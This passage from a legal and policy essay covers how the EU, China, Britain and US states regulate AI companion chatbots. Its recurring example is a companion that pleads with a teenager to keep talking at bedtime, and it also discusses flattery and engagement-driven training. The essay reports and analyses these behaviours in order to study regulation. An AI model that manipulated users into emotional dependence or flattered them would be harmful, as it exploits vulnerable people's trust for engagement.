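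The guidelines also note that psychological harm may build up over time without being apparent at first, and they include cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant. The other factors are the harm's severity, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. A regulator could therefore present months of conversations together in court, even if no single reply looked dangerous.

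Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first could break the law because it uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially causing significant harm such as suicidal behaviour. The second has a human-like design that makes users more engaged, but it does not break the law because it does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps might look much the same to their engineers, because they differ mainly in their effects on users.

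Significant harm is the hardest element to prove in a case against an AI companion. The Commission says the effect on the individual must be material and significant in each case, so a regulator cannot add up slight effects on a million people. The best experiments so far, by Ibrahim and colleagues on flattery and by Kirk and colleagues on warmth, mostly found slight effects, and few regulators would want to base a case on them alone.

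Causation is also hard to prove. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee, such as depression with causes elsewhere in the user's life. Surveys of heavy users do little to rule out such causes. Because the bans carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission also wants authorities to read them narrowly, although it recommends precaution when the harm to children is uncertain.

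In the goodnight example, a regulator could argue that the chatbot exploits a teenager's age and that the extra hour a night is a material distortion of the teenager's behaviour. It would then need evidence of harm. The Commission's list of harms to children includes lost sleep and less time with other people, so sleep records or a change at school might be enough. The example includes neither. The regulator could still argue that such harm was reasonably likely, but it would need supporting research on teenagers.

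The guidelines bring Article 5 close to the law of negligence by making it "particularly relevant" whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. In Kaplow's terms, the ban works largely as a standard, because the Act names manipulation but leaves authorities to decide case by case which manipulation is unlawful. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). Other European laws continue to apply alongside Article 5, and Italy fined Replika's maker under data protection law.

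### Disclosure, and two proposals that would go further

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. A regulator enforcing it does not have to prove harm or distorted behaviour. The Commission treats disclosure as a way to reduce deception but accepts that some techniques may distort behaviour despite a notice. The duty would probably change little for regular users of a companion chatbot, who mostly know already that it is AI.

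In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reported for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two relevant laws, but neither is in force. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

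The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, 2026, is the more direct of the two. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would cover both AI companions and general chatbots if minors can access them. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are very small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch such a chatbot on automatically or display it prominently.

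Under this wording, the provider must avoid dependence itself, so nobody has to prove further harm, the element that makes Article 5 so hard to use. The difficulty is instead in predicting dependence. Roeingh asks how a provider can distinguish it from the attachment expected when a chatbot comforts a lonely teenager, and points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also criticises the proposal for not mentioning model training, where much agreeable and empathic behaviour originates. That omission may matter less than it seems, since the duty covers a system's behaviour regardless of its cause.

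Politicians have described the proposal more broadly than its text supports. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the text as permitting companionship and restricting only the design choices that turn it into dependence.

The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception addresses the most serious objection, that a chatbot might forget a child's suicidal remarks from the night before. It might also cover a peanut allergy, which critics of New York's law raised as a concern. It is uncertain whether the restriction would curb attachment, because memory made little difference to the adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The Commission's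 other reason, that memory lets a company accumulate sensitive information about a child, does not depend on that evidence.

The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, came on November 11, 2026, and would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it. If adopted, the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

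Article 10 of that proposal would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would combine this standard with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could extend without a new law as regulators learn more. Article 10 has no requirement of significant harm. A regulator could argue that a companion's plea at bedtime is manipulation through an interface, though a company might answer that "interface" covers buttons and menus, not what a model writes.

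A change to the definition of vulnerable consumers may matter as much for AI companions. The new definition would cover age, disability, credulity and any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgment. A recently bereaved adult who confides in a chatbot every night might well qualify, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act would not cover that person.

The rules on addictive design appear to rely more on choice. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users would be able to disable addictive features such as endless scrolling. An off switch suits a feature that users can identify and want to remove. A switch for a companion's affection is harder to imagine, and the users most attached to it would be the least likely to turn it off. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise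 of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence.

### China's measures on human-like AI

China regulated these services directly. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published interim measures on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that earlier Chinese rules on generative AI had concentrated on content, algorithms and data. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, describes the measures as the first to treat inducement through human-likeness as the central risk.

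The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The word "continuing" was not in the draft of December 2025, reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), which covered any product that simulated a personality and interacted emotionally with people. The final measures probably do not cover an assistant that consoles someone once, but they may cover one that people confide in every night.

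The draft combined a harm list with open-ended duties. The list began with familiar Chinese restrictions on content such as threats to national security, obscenity, gambling, violence and defamation, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). It then covered conduct specific to AI companions. Providers could not damage users' mental health through emotional manipulation, set "emotional traps" that led users into unreasonable decisions, or make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Some of these entries are as open-ended as Connecticut's "inappropriate emotional dependence".

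The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. California's and New York's lists do not require providers to look for dependence in this way. The draft also set some precise rules, such as a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. For minors, it required a special mode and a guardian's consent to emotional companionship services. The final measures replaced the draft, so its clauses show what the regulator set out to control but do not establish what providers must do now.

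A duty to detect dependence would suit the goodnight example better than any ban on particular words. A provider that tracked use would see the teenager's sessions lengthen and would have to respond, even if the chatbot's language was harmless. But the provider would have to analyse users' emotions continuously, including those of people who were not struggling, and would hold a record of who was lonely and when. The duty would also need a threshold for dependence, which researchers have not established.

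The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final measures on other grounds in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that the definitions need work, that it is unclear which companies the measures bind, and that the measures identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They would add examples to the general definition, give direct and indirect providers different duties, take users' mental condition into account and require a risk assessment in advance. The criticism about vulnerability also applies to Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which sorts people into groups and so misses those who become vulnerable through using a chatbot.

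### Wu's case for a relational duty of care

Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, includes that weakness in a broader argument about AI companions used for mental health support. As summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that EU law rests on individual rights and product safety, and that neither approach suits harm that arises within a continuing relationship. The argument covers the AI Act and the laws on medical devices, data protection, online platforms and product liability.

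Wu identifies three mismatches. First, reasoning about rights is poorly suited to relational harm. Someone who claims that a company violated a right usually points to an interference, such as misuse of personal data, but in the goodnight example the user agrees to stay every evening and no single message has much effect. Second, the law treats vulnerability as a fixed trait, although a companion can create it. Third, regulating a product is different from overseeing continuous care. Safety law mainly examines a product when it goes on sale, but the risk from a companion depends on what later develops between it and a particular user.

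As a remedy, Wu proposes a "relational duty of care". The idea comes from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that derives obligations from people's needs and their dependence on one another. A user's serious need would trigger the duty, even if the company had never agreed to look after anyone. The company that operates the app would bear most of the duty, and other companies in the supply chain would share it. Courts and regulators would use the duty to interpret fundamental rights and the broadly worded safety standards already in EU law, and Wu does not ask for a new code.

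The Commission can partly answer with the guidelines on Article 5, which recognise dependence, cumulative effects and harm that appears late, and which allow a regulator to treat the exploitation of loneliness as manipulation under (a). The proposed KIDS Act would add monitoring after release. These provisions narrow the second and third mismatches, at least on paper. They narrow the first less, because a regulator using Article 5 must still trace significant harm to a distorted decision, and a duty that only helps to interpret the law could not remove that requirement.

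In practice, the proposed duty would also push providers towards the emotional monitoring in China's draft, and perhaps towards keeping the memories that the KIDS Act would restrict, because a company cannot respond to serious need without noticing it. Serious need may also be the wrong trigger for gradual dependence. The duty would protect someone in crisis, but the teenager in the goodnight example may have had no serious need when the conversations began, and may not obviously have one three months later. Unless courts treated growing reliance as a need in itself, the duty would begin too late to prevent the kind of harm that Wu says existing law overlooks.

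## Fiduciary duties and the duty of loyalty

Wu's proposed duty would begin when a user is in serious need. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, to act in another person's interests. That duty can begin earlier than Wu's, when someone comes to rely on a person or company with power over their interests. If the provider of a companion chatbot were a fiduciary, a court considering the goodnight example would ask whose interests the chatbot's plea served, and could find a breach even if the teenager had come to no harm.

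Several scholars want the law to treat chatbot companies as fiduciaries, and a North Carolina bill would have imposed a duty of loyalty on them. None of the state laws described so far imposes such a duty.

### What makes a relationship fiduciary

People often have to rely on expertise they cannot check. A patient may not know whether she needs an operation, and the surgeon who advises her may earn more if she has it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) explains fiduciary duties as a response to this imbalance. These duties apply to doctors, lawyers, investment advisers, company directors and the guardians of children, all of whom could easily take advantage of the people who depend on them.

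A fiduciary relationship requires more than power over someone, since employers have a great deal of power over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) sets out the further conditions. One party makes decisions that affect interests central to the other's welfare. The other cannot adequately guard against those decisions and comes to rely on the first party's judgment. The first party has also undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest. Trustees are fiduciaries because of their position, but a relationship can also become fiduciary because of how the parties behave. Chatbot companies belong to no established category of fiduciary, so unless a legislature creates one for them, a user would have to persuade a court that the facts of their case made the company a fiduciary.

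Scholars divide the resulting duties in slightly different ways, but the usual ones are these:

- loyalty, which forbids fiduciaries to put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the beneficiary's;
- care, which requires competent judgment and reasonable efforts to find out what that judgment depends on;
- confidentiality, which protects what the beneficiary reveals;
- disclosure, sometimes called candour, which covers conflicts of interest and other facts that the beneficiary needs to know.

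Lange adds good faith, meaning that fiduciaries must use their authority for purposes the beneficiary could reasonably expect.

The duty of loyalty differs most from ordinary negligence, which compensates people only for harm, because it can be breached without causing any. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a business from which she personally profits breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because a person with a stake in a decision cannot be a reliable judge of it. Courts have long been strict about this. In a 1928 case quoted by the blog TeachPrivacy, New York's highest court held a businessman to "something stricter than the morals of the market place" after he took a valuable new lease without telling his partner.

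A fiduciary must eliminate any conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise, the fiduciary must keep the conflict from influencing decisions and, if that fails too, must give up the activity.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended this reasoning to internet companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) and then in a longer article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). An information fiduciary is a person or business that has taken on special duties regarding the information it obtains through its relationship with someone, according to the definition quoted in *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020).

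In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin compares companies such as Facebook and Google to lawyers. Clients have to tell their lawyers embarrassing things, cannot easily judge the lawyers' work and would suffer if the lawyers used the information against them. Balkin argues that people are in a similar position with these companies, which collect data about them, use it to predict and control what they do, and sell others access to them. He concludes that the companies should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. The duties would "run with the data", so a company could share data only with others bound by the same duties.

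The analogy is also meant to answer a First Amendment objection. American companies can argue that limiting how they use or share information limits their speech. But the law already stops lawyers and doctors from revealing what people tell them in confidence, and few regard that as censorship. Balkin reasons that a legislature has more freedom to regulate a company that has a similar relationship of trust with its users.

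Balkin also proposes a bargain with the industry. Online companies have broader immunity from liability for what their users post than the First Amendment requires. In return for this immunity, they would have to accept fiduciary duties, let rival services connect to theirs and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms.

A duty centred on data only partly fits emotionally engaging chatbots. It would clearly cover a companion app that sold a user's confessions to an advertiser. But it might not cover the chatbot in the goodnight example, which may use no information about the teenager, since a plea of loneliness could work on almost anyone.

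### Loyalty as serving someone's best interests

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose a better-suited duty, which would forbid companies to process data or design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The design part could cover how a chatbot talks. The duty would arise when a company invites a person's trust and controls their data and online experience, and the person exposes vulnerabilities believing that no harm will follow. A companion chatbot that presents itself as a friend and encourages confessions meets those conditions more clearly than a search engine does.

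Richards and Hartzog distinguish two meanings of loyalty. One is obedience, which lawyers owe their clients. They can give advice but must in the end follow the client's instructions, even mistaken ones. The other is serving a person's best interests, which allows the trustee of a teenage orphan to refuse to buy sports cars with the trust's money and pay for an education instead. Richards and Hartzog choose the second meaning for digital services because, they argue, most users have much less knowledge and power than the companies.

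A companion chatbot designed to obey its user would talk for as long as a lonely user wished and agree with whatever the user said, roughly as flattering models already do. One designed for the user's best interests would sometimes have to disagree or let the conversation end.

One worry is that "best interests" is vague. Richards and Hartzog would limit the duty to what people have exposed to the company. They would also let legislators add specific rules, or presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. A legislature could, for example, apply this presumption to AI companions that plead with users not to leave. If a companion asked a 15-year-old to stay, the provider would have to show that this served the child's interests, and a court could accept a good explanation. This would give companies more warning than a bare duty of loyalty and more room to defend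 themselves than an outright ban.

### The case for applying the duty to chatbots

Erickson bases the duty more on how companies design chatbots to behave than on the data they collect. A company that makes a chatbot seem attentive, understanding and competent to advise invites people to treat the chatbot as an adviser, so it should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Such a "digital fiduciary" would put the user's best interests ahead of engagement, protect confidences and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the chatbot would have to reveal this when a user asked about small-business loans.

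Erickson argues that a chatbot differs from tools such as a hammer, from which nobody expects loyalty, because it simulates a personal relationship and offers guidance on every part of someone's life. Erickson adds that the duties can in any case fall on the company. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) likewise uses "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds duties owed by its operator.

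Acting in people's best interests can mean refusing what they want. Erickson would let a chatbot give information about vaping, with a warning, but have it refuse to advise on self-harm. For cases in between, Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. Nightly companionship is one of these cases, because it may comfort a user at first and isolate them later.

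Fraser and colleagues favour a general duty of care partly because of an argument they attribute to Tarmio Frei and Greta Sparzynski, legal researchers in Hamburg: people are especially vulnerable in digital settings, so they may legitimately expect platforms to act in their best interests. Companies encourage that expectation. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) quotes the opening words of Replika's website, which describe the product as "Always on your side." Under Lange's test, a user could cite such a promise as evidence of an undertaking.

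Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, doubt that a company can lower users' expectations by telling them that the chatbot is only software. People have attributed feelings to chatbots since the 1960s even when they knew better, and knowing that the listener is artificial can lead socially anxious users to confide more. Frei and Sparzynski therefore suggest a duty of loyalty that would require providers to detect emergencies and prevent harmful dependence. In the earlier paper on changes to AI companions, Lange argues that disclaimers do not cancel obligations. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust cannot escape obligations to that client by writing "no fiduciary relationship is intended" into the contract.

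Users' expectations are still an uncertain basis for a duty of loyalty. The law would protect only legitimate expectations, so a judge would first have to decide whether users are entitled to expect loyalty from a commercial app. That is much the same question as whether the app's maker owes them loyalty.

Lange's account would cover some general-purpose assistants as well as companions. Coverage depends on what the company built the system for, how much personal disclosure the system invites and how long the company intends people to use it. An assistant that someone has used for months, adjusted with custom instructions and trusted with personal details would qualify, though the duties would be stricter for companions. This approach avoids the disputes over exemptions that recur across the state laws, but a company might struggle to tell when it had begun to owe a casual user loyalty.

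### Training for engagement

Lange distinguishes between the kinds of measure companies use to judge and train their models. Measuring whether users benefit creates no conflict of interest. Relying on user satisfaction is at first a question of competence, because satisfaction is an imperfect guide to benefit. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the measure is misleading, for instance because people rate flattery highly, and does not correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a clear conflict of interest, because the company gains when users stay, whether or not staying is good for them.

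On this view, the provider in the goodnight example would be in breach if it had trained its chatbot to maximise retention, regardless of what the extra hour a night did to the teenager. A court would need evidence of how the provider trained the model, but not the evidence of harm that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires, or proof that anyone intended the plea, which Connecticut's wording may demand.

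To keep the conflict from influencing design, Lange recommends that companies separate the teams responsible for engagement targets from those that shape the chatbot's behaviour, record the reasons for design decisions, and submit their training methods to independent review. Lange concedes that this may work less well than it does in finance, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a company may train its model to increase a measure of engagement. Lange concludes that a company that cannot separate its interest in engagement from the chatbot's behaviour must stop the conflicted activity. That would be severe for companies that depend on retaining users, and a court might hesitate to order it where users had suffered no harm.

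### Charging for intimacy

Charging for companionship is easier to defend. Doctors and lawyers charge fees, and Lange accepts that a loyal company may make a profit. A flat monthly price that users know before they grow attached seems compatible with loyalty, although it still gives the company a reason to keep them from leaving.

The conflict is sharper when a company uses the attachment to sell something. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. A companion might profess love and then ask for payment to continue, or suggest an upgrade just after a user confides a bereavement. Erickson gives the parallel of a doctor who manipulates a patient into costly treatment that brings no benefit. Connecticut's list already forbids companions from making such demands on minors. A duty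 of loyalty could also protect adults and cover sales tactics that legislators had not thought to list.

### Changing or withdrawing a persona

When a company changes an AI companion's personality, it can hurt the users it means to protect. Lange cites research by De Freitas and colleagues which found that the share of posts about mental health in Replika's user community rose roughly fivefold after the app's February 2023 update. Lange also recounts that Character.AI tightened its content filters without notice in 2023 and 2024, and that characters people had talked to for months became evasive.

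Lange argues that a companion should not express commitments that the company is unwilling to keep, but does not argue that the company must maintain a persona forever. The company should announce important changes in advance and explain them, let users keep their conversation history, and give them time to decide whether to stay. If a company may close the service next month, a companion that promises never to leave fails the first requirement from the day the user signs up.

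More controversially, Lange argues that a company can breach its duties by changing a chatbot for users' own good. Suppose a company makes its assistant challenge people more often, even though it expects to lose business as a result, and explains the change beforehand. Lange still finds a breach of good faith, because users never authorised the company to decide how they should use the assistant. Such a change would need special justification, and the company should consider offering a setting that lets users choose.

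Richards and Hartzog's version of loyalty seems to point the other way. If users' best interests come first, a company with good reason to think its companion is too flattering should correct it even if users object. But Lange's duty of care would require the company to monitor for gradual harm and act when it found some, so the disagreement is only about changes made before there is evidence of harm. Many decisions about a companion's personality may fall into that category, because the best experiments on flattery and warmth found mostly slight effects.

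Lange accepts changes that the law requires or that protect minors, provided that safety is the real reason and the company tells users. New York's second law will soon require many such changes, because companions will have to stop professing feelings to minors. A provider with a duty of candour to its users would have to warn them before their companion's manner changed.

### Directors' duties to shareholders

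Lina Khan and David Pozen, then law scholars at Columbia, made the best-known case against Balkin. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they question whether the concept suits companies whose business depends on pervasive surveillance. They argue that company directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that a second set of duties to users would divide the directors' loyalties, because what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. Facebook could hardly put users first without giving up advertising based on their behaviour, and Balkin had ruled out requiring that.

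Balkin replied in 2020 that the model is "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders. It is meant to give companies a legal reason to serve interests that they often claim to respect but do not. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, gives a fuller answer. Corporate law requires directors to keep the company within the law. If a statute obliged the company to be loyal to its users, directors would have to ensure it complied, even when this reduced profits. Large financial firms already operate on these terms. Goldman Sachs often acts as a fiduciary for its customers, and so does BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for customers at the end of 2020. The directors of both firms still owe loyalty to shareholders.

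Tuch's legal argument is stronger than Khan and Pozen's, but they also make the practical argument that a company has little incentive to honour a duty that conflicts with how it makes money. Tuch accepts that strict duties could force major changes and cut off some sources of income, and suggests that these changes might be desirable. Balkin also expected the model to transform existing businesses.

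Some of Khan and Pozen's other objections are weaker against chatbots than against Facebook. They pointed out that Facebook provides access to a network rather than individual judgment like a doctor's, and that it collects far more data than that requires. A companion chatbot responds to each person individually, and it can hardly do so without learning about them. Paying subscribers also give the company a source of income other than advertising. But Khan and Pozen's point about consent still applies, because the beneficiary of a fiduciary relationship normally understands its main terms, and few users can know what a company trained its chatbot to maximise.

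Khan and Pozen also fear that fiduciary duties would distract legislators from the power of dominant companies. Balkin and Lange both answer that the duties should accompany competition law and other regulation.

### Loyalty bills and the fear of overcorrection

Legislators first considered such duties for companies that hold personal data. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the federal Data Care Act in 2018, and a New York privacy bill followed in 2019, but neither became law. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, a response to Khan and Pozen, noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and treated Balkin's idea as more useful for drafting legislation. The EU has gone further for data intermediaries, which are services that arrange data sharing. Its Data Governance Act of 2022 makes them fiduciaries, according to Benthall and Shekman,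 but companion apps are not ordinarily data intermediaries.

North Carolina's SB 624 would have applied the idea to chatbots by giving platforms a duty of loyalty to their users, including obligations to respond to emergencies and prevent harmful dependence. Frei and Sparzynski praise the bill's more specific requirements, under which providers would have had to explain that a companion is a statistical model without feelings or preferences, and to obtain users' informed consent.

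*AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the duty is vague and that existing case law does not define it. Companies afraid of liability might therefore overcorrect by making companions harder to use for minors or even for everyone. ITIF prefers narrower measures, such as clear disclosure, limits on reward systems that resemble gambling, and a role for licensed professionals in designing mental health chatbots. It also opposed Minnesota's SF 1857, which would have banned minors from using chatbots for recreation. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws in September 2026. North Carolina and Minnesota were not among them, so neither bill had become law by then.

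ITIF's prediction is plausible, because a provider that cannot tell what loyalty requires may well decide that teenagers are not worth the risk. However, ITIF gives no example of a company that has reacted this way. Precise rules can also lead to overcorrection, as the peanut allergy example shows in the case of New York's restrictions on memory. A duty of loyalty would let the chatbot remember the allergy, because that plainly serves the child.

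A duty of loyalty might also restrain some overcorrection by companies. A company that abruptly cut off a teenager's access to an AI companion solely to reduce its own legal risk would be putting its interests ahead of the user's. The duty would not help a teenager whom the company had refused to accept as a user, because the company would owe that teenager no loyalty.

The 2025 laws in New York and California contain no duty of loyalty, and neither do the longer lists that followed there and in Connecticut. Tobey and colleagues also don't include one among the common requirements they found across the twelve states. Frei and Sparzynski point to a Vermont law against designs that predictably cause emotional harm or compulsive use, but that law is a design code for services that children use. It targets harmful effects and does not require companies to put users' interests ahead of their own.

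## Design codes for children and the free speech challenges to them

Vermont's law is a design code, a set of standards for building online services that children are likely to use. The first such code was British. It combines an open-ended duty to consider children's best interests with narrower standards on data, settings and persuasion. Britain's data protection regulator has investigated a chatbot under the law behind the code. American states borrowed the model, but federal courts have since blocked large parts of California's version, some because they interfered with speech and others because companies could not tell what they prohibited.

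### The British code

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, wrote the Age Appropriate Design Code under the Data Protection Act 2018. Companies have had to conform to it since September 2021. It covers most commercial online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including those meant for adults. It can therefore apply to a general-purpose assistant, or to a companion app that bans teenagers in its terms but attracts them in practice, without anyone having to define "companion chatbot".

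The first of the code's fifteen standards makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in designing a service, a phrase that comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. Companies may still pursue their own commercial interests, so the standard demands less than a duty of loyalty. Three of the others matter most for chatbots:

- Before launch, the company must assess in writing the risks that its use of data creates for children, and decide how to reduce them.
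- It must not use children's data in ways that evidence has shown to harm their wellbeing, or that conflict with industry codes, other regulations or government advice.
- It must not use "nudge techniques" to lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings.

The standard on nudging would not cover the goodnight example, because a chatbot that begs a teenager to stay is not asking for data or for looser privacy settings. The ICO's guidance on detrimental use comes closer, because it addresses features that prolong use. It advises companies to present the choice to continue in neutral terms, without suggesting that a child will lose out by stopping. A chatbot that says it will be lonely does not follow that advice. But the code rests on data protection law, so the ICO would have to connect the plea to the provider's use of the teenager's personal data. The connection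 is clear if the chatbot draws on past conversations to make its plea, and weaker if it says the same thing to everyone.

The code creates no separate offence. The ICO and the courts take it into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law.

### The investigation of Snap's My AI

Snap released My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers of its messaging app Snapchat in February 2023 and to the app's other users in April. Snapchat accepts users from the age of 13.

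In October 2023, the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which is a proposal that the company can contest. The ICO provisionally found that Snap's assessment of My AI before launch had not adequately considered the risks the new technology posed to users' data, particularly the data of those aged 13 to 17. If the ICO had confirmed the notice, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI in Britain until it completed an adequate assessment.

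Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and described the safeguards it had adopted. In May 2024, the ICO closed the investigation after concluding that the revised assessment complied with the law. It imposed no fine and issued no final enforcement notice, and My AI stayed available throughout. The ICO warned other companies to assess such risks before they release a product.

The suspected breach lay in the assessment itself, so the ICO did not need evidence of harm, which a regulator using Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would need. But the ICO also never had to decide whether an artificial friend served a 14-year-old's best interests or encouraged dependence. A company can satisfy a duty to assess risks with a careful document and leave the product mostly unchanged, unless the regulator also disputes the company's judgement about which risks are acceptable.

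### California's code and the ruling on risk reports

California's legislature unanimously passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modelled on the British code, according to Courthouse News. The Act required businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children, and either to estimate users' ages or to give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. Businesses could not use a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or wellbeing, and they could use data in some other ways only if doing so served "the best interests of children". They also could not use "dark patterns" (interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose) to lead a child into any action they had reason to know was materially detrimental to the child.

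The last rule goes further than the British standard on nudging, and a state lawyer might have used it in the goodnight example, but California never got to enforce it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect, and in 2023 federal judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act while the case continued.

NetChoice relied on the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains the tests that courts apply. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its topic or message. They presume such a law unconstitutional unless the state proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech regardless of its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve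 an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that compel someone to express a particular message usually face strict scrutiny too.

In August 2024, three months after the ICO closed the Snap case, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's requirement that businesses write risk reports, the counterpart of the tool the ICO had used. The court held that the reports compelled speech because a business had to give its opinion on whether its service exposed children to harmful content. The business also had to reduce that exposure, which in the court's view made private companies censors for the state. The court said California could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents to use them or enforced existing criminal laws.

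The court did not object to every duty to protect children's data. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling partly because it separated rules about content from ordinary privacy rules, which often raise no constitutional problem.

The Ninth Circuit also lifted most of the rest of Freeman's order because she had not done the analysis required for NetChoice's facial challenge, which attacked the law as written rather than its application to a particular company. The Supreme Court had held a few weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that a court hearing such a challenge must work out everything the law covers and weigh the unconstitutional applications against the legitimate ones.

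### Content and vagueness in the 2026 ruling

Freeman blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, this time because of how it defined the businesses it covered. She held that no one could tell whether children were likely to use a service without examining its content, so the entire Act was content-based.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed on March 12, 2026, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026). The definition lists six indicators, any one of which is enough to bring a business under the Act. Some depend on content, such as cartoons or celebrities that appeal to children, but others depend only on audience figures. California pointed out that children might also use services for ride-hailing, ticket sales and payments, which publish little content. NetChoice had not shown how the definition applied across all these businesses, so its challenge failed on the evidence so far, though the court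 did not hold that the definition was constitutional in every case.

The rule on estimating ages survived for similar reasons. The court observed that the rule did not restrict content on its face, and that a business could avoid estimating ages by giving all users a child's privacy protections.

California lost on the wording of its prohibitions. Courts strike down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or it invites arbitrary enforcement, and they are stricter when speech is involved. California offered clear cases of material detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend gambling. Judge Smith called these extreme examples and said the difficult ones were "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The Act also referred to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable for one child's reaction. The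 words "reason to know" did not help, because a company cannot have reason to know of a harm the law does not define.

California argued that "best interests" had a settled meaning in family law. But a family court decides what is best for one child after hearing about that child's circumstances, whereas the Act required a business to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. The court therefore kept the four restrictions on data use and the dark patterns rule blocked.

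Lost sleep is the most likely harm in the goodnight example, and the judges named it as something a company could not confidently classify. Britain uses the same phrase about best interests without this difficulty, largely because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. The British standard on detrimental use also refers to industry codes and government advice, while California's Act gave companies no such guidance.

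The ruling took effect on April 3, 2026, as Pozza, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*. Companies are now subject to the Act's requirements on age estimation, private default settings, notices that children can understand, and signals that show a child when someone is monitoring them. The vague prohibitions and the requirement for risk reports remain blocked.

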